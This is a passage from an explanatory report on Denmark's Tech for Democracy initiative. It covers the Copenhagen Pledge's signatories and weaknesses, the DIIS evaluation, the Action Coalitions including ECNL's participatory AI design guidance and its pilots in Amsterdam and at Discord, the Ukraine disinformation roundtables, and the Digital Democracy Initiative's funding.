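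The 33 government pledges may come from fewer than 33 countries, since DIIS also describes these signatories as government agencies, and two agencies from one country could each have signed. In autumn 2022, TechTarget's *Tech for democracy gains traction but may pay lip service* reported that 20 national governments besides Denmark supported the pledge.

Engtoft Larsen counted UN agencies among the signatories in December 2022, but nobody who completed the survey chose "multilateral organisation", although the form offered it. UN bodies did take part in the coalitions, so she may have been thinking of partners in general. Alternatively, a UN agency may have signed under another heading.

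Signatories most often chose sharing best practices (area 2, 80 percent) and the human rights-based approach (area 1, 78 percent). They least often chose digital public goods (area 3) and digital divides (area 6), at 58 percent each. DIIS regards areas 1, 2 and 5 as more general, so signatories leaned towards commitments they could meet in many ways.

The differences between types of signatory are more surprising. Only 53 percent of civil society organisations chose to develop digital public goods, compared with 61 percent of government signatories and 67 percent of companies, probably because building software takes engineers and money. Fewer than half of the government signatories chose to work on digital divides, although governments can pay for internet access and schools in a way that few charities can. Governments also chose fewer areas on average than other signatories. They may have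 been more cautious about what they promised, or a single agency with a narrow mandate may have signed.

In their written plans, most signatories expected to act largely through networks and coalitions. Others promised training, research, new apps or changes to their internal policies, and some said they would expect the same standards from business partners. Few had the power to propose international rules, so those who wanted better regulation mostly planned to hold discussions and send their views to bodies such as the EU. Only three signatories explicitly made funding a key part of their plans. Many others would presumably have paid for their own projects, but a small organisation that needed money for a helpline would have found few offers.

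### What a voluntary pledge can achieve

The Copenhagen Pledge has no legal force, and signatories face no penalty for doing nothing. In a report commissioned by the foreign ministry, DIIS praised the pledge's strong language on the tech sector's responsibilities. But it found "limited efforts" to uphold the commitments or monitor the signatories, and concluded that the pledge's impact was "yet to be seen".

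Industry analysts had raised the same problem in TechTarget in 2022. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research pointed out that companies did not have to prove they were keeping their promises, and he expected the pledge to have little effect. He preferred visible help, such as Elon Musk's decision to provide Starlink satellite internet in Ukraine. That did more for Ukrainians than a signature, but it is an odd model for democratic control of technology because it leaves the owner able to cut off a country's internet access.

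Vernon Keenan, another analyst, objected that the signatories never say what their "shared democratic values" are. The pledge does leave democracy undefined, but his objection is less convincing about human rights, because the signatories refer to international human rights law, which governments and courts have spent decades interpreting. A company deciding whether it may give a journalist's messages to the police can find guidance in that law, though not in the pledge.

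One argument for a voluntary pledge is that there was no alternative in 2021. Companies and charities cannot join a treaty, and states can take years to agree on one. Engtoft Larsen argued that regulation was not yet enough on its own, and Denmark could offer a voluntary pledge immediately. Because signing required so little, small organisations in Accra or Nairobi could sign the same text as Google. A demanding pledge with audits would have excluded many of them, and some large companies would probably not have signed either.

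A shared text also gives people from different sectors the same words. The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Action coalition on responsible technology* asked newcomers to read the pledge and be committed to human rights in technology, and quoted area 1 to explain what that commitment meant. The coalition helped companies improve their human rights due diligence, which means finding and dealing with the harm they may cause. But its members already used UN principles on business and human rights, so the pledge was not their only common ground.

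The pledge may be most useful as something critics can quote against its signatories. TechTarget did this when it named Austria and Tunisia as signatory governments that critics had accused of weakening free expression, although the Austrian proposal dated from 2019 and so could not have breached the later pledge. If a signatory company sold surveillance software to a government that jails journalists, a campaign group could ask how the sale fitted with area 1. The company might ignore the question, but it could no longer say that human rights were not its concern. This works best against companies with a reputation to protect, and only when campaigners have time to check what signatories do.

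The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026, which Microsoft also signed, is more specific than the Copenhagen Pledge. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Like the Pledge, it sets no deadlines, and the French group CeSIA thinks it lacks effective enforcement, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

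Denmark could have made the pledge stronger without making it binding. DIIS recommended publicising the signatories and holding them to account, and suggested a global event where they would discuss what they had done. The ministry already had a written plan from each signatory. It could have published the plans under the signatories' names, with their consent, and surveyed them again a year later about the results.

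## What the coalitions did and how the initiative was judged

Members of an Action Coalition had to contribute something, whereas an organisation could sign the Copenhagen Pledge without taking on new work. One organisation usually led each coalition and recruited partners from other sectors. People joining the coalition on AI design, for example, emailed its organisers, chose the themes that interested them, and gave time to workshops or publications. Several coalitions set up mailing lists for people who wanted to follow the work without joining. According to DIIS, some coalitions had a more formal structure than others, and many organisations paid for the work themselves.

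DIIS counts ten coalitions, which fall into four themes. Engtoft Larsen told the Bertelsmann Foundation in December 2022 that partners had come together on "twelve different issues". She may have included other groups, such as the Ukraine roundtables, but neither she nor DIIS explained the difference.

| Theme | Coalition | Main results, according to DIIS |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of women online | Content Moderation for Women Human Rights Defenders | A report on harassment and censorship, with interviews covering six places, including Ukraine and Kenya |
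| | Global Partnership for Action on Gender-based Online Harassment and Abuse | A collection of international best practices, and meetings on comparable data |
| Information and elections | Trustworthy Information Online | Recommendations for governments |
| | Information Integrity in Elections | Meetings between national and global organisations on local election problems |
| Accountability | Responsible Technology | A map of who is responsible for what in technologies such as surveillance and social media |
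| | Meaningful Transparency | No separate result |
| | National Human Rights Institutions as Digital Rights Watchdogs | An alliance of institutions from more than 20 countries, and a tool to help them define their role |
| Participation | Civic Engagement in AI Design | Draft guidance on involving people in human rights impact assessments |
| | The Will for the Web | A survey of more than 7,000 civil society organisations |
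| | Tech Solutions to #Unmute Civil Society | Work on making UN meetings more accessible |

Most of these results are documents, meetings or networks, and DIIS rarely reports what anyone did with them. The AI design guidance is easier to follow up because its publisher tested it and wrote about the tests.

### The guidance on AI design

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a non-profit that works on the rights of civil society, set up the coalition on Civic Engagement in AI Design. According to ECNL's *Action Coalition on Civic Engagement in AI Design* (2022), the coalition's partners included the European Disability Forum, a law professor in Turin, and the director of SocietyInside, which studies public trust in technology. Engineers and lawyers can complete a human rights impact assessment without meeting anyone the system will affect. The coalition wanted to help them involve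 those people early enough to make a difference.

ECNL's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement* (2023), which ECNL and SocietyInside released that March, credits the coalition among its contributors. The current version, ECNL's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), has the same structure but adds technical advice and covers large language models. More than 300 people and groups took part in the consultations for it.

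The guidance has three parts: a shared purpose, a trustworthy process and visible impact. The municipality that wants AI to help with sickness benefit claims would first agree with applicants and others on a purpose that serves more than its own interest. That purpose might be to decide claims faster without wrongly refusing more people, rather than just to save caseworkers' time. ECNL also advises finding a senior manager who will back the work.

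The municipality would then plan the process in four steps:

1. Identify the barriers. Applicants may suspect that nothing they say will matter, and developers may fear that the project will take twice as long. ECNL wants organisers to explain in advance what they cannot change, so that people can decide whether to take part.
2. Decide when to involve people. ECNL recommends starting before the design stage, when the municipality can still conclude that it does not need AI, and continuing after the system is in use. When developers choose the data, applicants might point out that a postcode can reveal a person's ethnic background.
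3. Decide whom to involve. Organisers ask who will feel the effects directly, indirectly or only in certain circumstances, whose help they need, and who has expertise or relevant experience. Here the list might include applicants, their relatives, caseworkers, doctors, researchers and people whose claims the municipality has refused before.
4. Choose the methods, such as interviews, discussion groups, polls or joint design sessions. ECNL often recommends independent facilitators, and it wants organisers to use plain language and consider paying participants for their time.

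In the third step, organisers also sort groups by how strongly the system affects them and how much influence they have. ECNL's example places elderly people who know little about AI among the groups that the system affects little. That would be a mistake in a benefits office, where people can lose their income because of software they have never heard of.

Visible impact has five phases. The municipality gets the support of the departments that will have to act, analyses what participants said, and tells them what it will change and why it has rejected the rest. It then considers their response and makes any further changes before the system goes into use. Finally, it evaluates the process together with the participants.

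This gives people a say much earlier than a caseworker's review of a finished recommendation does, but the municipality still makes the decision. In its release notes for the 2025 version, ECNL wrote that engagement is meaningful only when it produces concrete results, which can include abandoning a system whose risks nobody can reduce. But an organisation may reject recommendations if it explains why, so a municipality could follow all the steps, learn that most applicants oppose the system, publish its reasons and introduce it anyway.

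### Tests in Amsterdam and at Discord

Amsterdam used the guidance while developing a "scan bike", a bicycle with cameras and software that recognises objects such as building containers, scaffolding and portable toilets. According to the City of Amsterdam (2024), 862 residents answered a survey on camera images in August 2023, and the city used the survey to recruit panel members. Ten residents came to the first meeting in February 2024. ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (2025) describes a focus group of about 40 people and a panel of 15 that included both supporters and critics of AI. The city set aside €30,000 for their participation.

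In design sessions that spring, participants discussed four options for the data, from storing many images to recording only the location of objects. They also suggested lights and recognisable stickers, which the city adopted. ECNL reports that the city also changed how long it keeps data and when, where and how often it scans. Some members of the focus group asked whether the city should build the system at all. The project team let them discuss this, but the city went ahead.

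These specific changes are the best evidence that the guidance can work. ECNL also reports that participants trusted the city more, but it gives no figures. Both accounts come from organisations that ran the pilot. The process took months longer than usual. When researchers observed the bike on the street in July 2024, many residents did not fully understand what it was for, so the panel's involvement had not yet benefited the wider public much.

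The other test was at Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. ECNL worked with the team that builds AI models to detect bullying and harassment, with a focus on teenagers. According to ECNL's *From theory to practice* (2025), they held sessions in Amsterdam, Lisbon, San Francisco and Taipei between June 2024 and February 2025, and consulted young people online. Two foundations paid for ECNL's work, and Discord covered participants' costs.

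Participants told Discord that teenage slang changes weekly and that sarcasm can reverse the meaning of a message. In *Designing safer player spaces with AI*, Discord said only that it was reviewing the findings, and named no product changes. ECNL could make recommendations but not enforce them, and it did not audit the company. According to ECNL, Discord promised to use the feedback and report on the results. Without such a report, outsiders cannot tell whether the consultations had the visible impact that the guidance requires.

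The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also lists the guidance, which makes it easier to find but does not show that anyone uses it. ECNL is considering further pilots on AI agents, according to its *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle*.

### The Ukraine roundtables

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Danish foreign ministry and International Media Support, a Danish non-profit, organised closed online meetings about disinformation. DIIS reports that representatives of the Ukrainian government, civil society and leading technology companies took part. They discussed working with local fact-checkers and setting up centres to monitor platforms where the risk of cyberattacks was high. DIIS says the meetings led to concrete measures, including steps to identify credible voices and make them more prominent.

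Engtoft Larsen told the Bertelsmann Foundation that the meetings had created working links between Ukrainian civil society and company headquarters in California, so that a platform could take down disinformation as soon as it appeared. She argued that the usual reporting channels were too slow and did not always lead to removal.

Speed matters in a war, when a false report about an evacuation route could get people killed. But a fast channel can also lead companies to remove true reports or legitimate criticism, and a government at war has a motive to label criticism as disinformation. Neither Engtoft Larsen nor DIIS describes any safeguards against this, or explains who could use the channel, what evidence a request needed, or whether people could appeal the removal of their posts. Nor do they say how many posts were removed or how many mistakes were made. The companies may have applied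 their normal rules and appeals, but the meetings were closed, so the public could not check.

This fits poorly with Engtoft Larsen's case for democratic control, because companies apparently decided what to remove after private requests. An emergency may justify that for a while, but publishing a log of removals once it was safe would have let others judge the decisions.

### Elections in Kenya and a global survey

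Few women were involved in Kenya's general election in August 2022, and they faced a great deal of misogyny on social media. Engtoft Larsen said that Tech for Democracy had responded by starting consultations with members of parliament, candidates and technology companies. She did not say what the companies agreed to do or whether the abuse decreased.

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) ran a separate pilot in Kenya to study how its fact-checking platform, iVerify, affected the reliability of information before and after the election. According to DIIS, the pilot produced guiding principles and a framework for monitoring iVerify. DIIS gives no figures on how many false claims the fact-checkers found or how many voters saw the corrections.

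The Will for the Web coalition surveyed grassroots organisations to learn how digitalisation affects them. More than 7,000 organisations from over 100 countries completed the first survey, and more than half of them agreed to take part in a second one about their wishes for the digital future. The first survey found persistent gaps in digital equality. Despite its size, it may not be representative. If the coalition collected the answers online, for example, it would have missed many of the organisations with the worst internet access.

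### How DIIS judged the initiative

For its report on the Year of Action, DIIS analysed the signatories' survey answers, read internal and public documents, and conducted more than thirty interviews with officials, civil society organisations and technology companies. It anonymised the interview answers, which probably helped people speak freely.

The institute produced the report for and with the foreign ministry, but the researchers take sole responsibility for the content. They stress that it covers selected activities and is not a formal evaluation of the initiative's effects. Most interviewees had a stake in Tech for Democracy, and some hoped it would continue, so the report's praise deserves some caution. Its criticism is more persuasive because neither the ministry nor the participants had much reason to exaggerate the problems.

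DIIS found that Tech for Democracy brought together organisations that had rarely worked with each other. Civil society groups gained access to policymakers and a larger audience, and companies learned from people who knew about human rights. DIIS thinks many of the partnerships would not have become as close without the initiative.

Many participants struggled to start a dialogue with the technology sector. Some companies spoke well of the initiative, but few set aside money or staff for it, and the sector was laying off ethics and human rights teams at the time. The companies that did invest were very engaged. One interviewee said their coalition began by asking how technology could support its work and ended by asking "how it can do no harm".

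Danish political support also wavered, and DIIS says this at times significantly damaged the initiative's chances of having an impact. Participants were often unsure of its goals and of who was responsible for what. A year was too short to build trust, find money and produce results. One interviewee said, "We needed a year of preparation before a year of action", and some coalitions were ready to begin only as the year ended.

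Organisations from the Global South signed the pledge in large numbers but had less influence in the coalitions. According to DIIS, coalitions often used them for their local knowledge, for instance to carry out pilot projects, and less often gave them a central role. This matters for an initiative about democracy because a group that only carries out a project has little say in its aims.

### Too close to the industry?

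Tech for Democracy relied on companies to cooperate in changing their own conduct. DIIS saw a "resonance dilemma" in this, because the more readily companies agree with the proposed changes, the less radical those changes are likely to be. A video platform might willingly pay for a media literacy campaign, which costs little and improves its reputation, but it would probably refuse to stop using personal data for targeted advertising, because it would lose much of its income. An initiative that needs the platform's consent will therefore tend to choose the campaign.

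The dilemma is only a tendency, since a company may accept a costly change if it expects a law to require it anyway or if its competitors have to make it too. But in both cases the pressure comes mainly from outside the partnership.

DIIS also reports criticism that Denmark was sometimes too closely aligned with the technology sector, which it links to the position and networks of the tech ambassador's office. An ambassador who needs access to companies has a reason to be polite to them, even if she criticises them in public. But DIIS does not name the critics or give an example, so the charge is hard to assess. The office's networks also allowed Denmark to bring together people whom other governments could not, and DIIS thought Denmark had handled lobbying well.

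DIIS still defended engaging with companies. It argued that the most productive changes come from within, as people there learn more and change their attitudes, and that smaller companies may be easier to work with than the giants. But it wanted "a firm hand more so than pats on the back", and it called regulation "as necessary as it is scant". This is close to Engtoft Larsen's view that diplomats should press companies while lawmakers write the rules. Changes that threaten a company's main source of income will usually require a law, though media literacy campaigns and design workshops can be useful without one.

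### The Digital Democracy Initiative

Few signatories had promised funding, but the Danish government later offered its own. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Digital Democracy Initiative* (2022) set out a programme that "is part of and complements" Tech for Democracy. The programme helps local civil society groups in the Global South use digital technology and protect themselves against surveillance, harassment and other digital threats. Its first budget was DKK 200 million for 2023 to 2026, with DKK 120 million for a project by CIVICUS, a global civil society alliance, and Global Focus, a Danish network of development organisations. Two digital rights groups, Access Now and the Digital Defenders Partnership, were to receive DKK 20 million each, and the ministry kept the rest for administration, further partnerships and later needs.

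The EU contributed €11 million to the programme, which it launched with Denmark in March 2023, according to the European Commission's *Promoting inclusive democracy in the digital age* (2023). By early 2026 the total budget had grown to DKK 388.5 million.

CIVICUS's *Quarterly Round-Up* (2026) reports that 1,793 organisations applied that spring for 15 places in the Digital Action Lab, which offers nine months of training and grants of 10,000 to 20,000 US dollars. In Brazil, two organisations with an online audience of more than 600,000 people and a WhatsApp chatbot are working against disinformation before the 2026 elections. Partners in Nigeria are preparing for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI. Organisations in Indonesia and sub-Saharan Africa run parts of the programme in their own regions, a larger role than many groups from the global South had in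 the Action Coalitions.

These figures show demand and activity, but not yet whether the groups became safer or more influential. To find out, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued a call for consultants, *Stocktaking of Results at Outcome level with Local Deep Dives*, which closed in March 2026 and offered DKK 900,000 for work beginning in May. The consultants were to assess changes across the programme, with three or four local studies, and help design a second phase if the ministry decided to have one.

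### Is Tech for Democracy still active?

In September 2026, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs still had a page describing Tech for Democracy in the present tense, with a contact address and a link to the initiative's website. The page is undated and lists no new activities. The ministry's page on tech diplomacy mentions more than 200 "Democracy initiative partners", roughly the number of signatories, but does not include the Action Coalitions as current work.

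Tech for Democracy therefore still exists officially but shows few signs of joint activity. Some of its work continues through the Digital Democracy Initiative and organisations such as ECNL, which revised the AI design guidance two years after first publishing it. DIIS had urged Denmark to keep leading the coalitions and warned that a multistakeholder initiative is extremely difficult to revive once it has ended.
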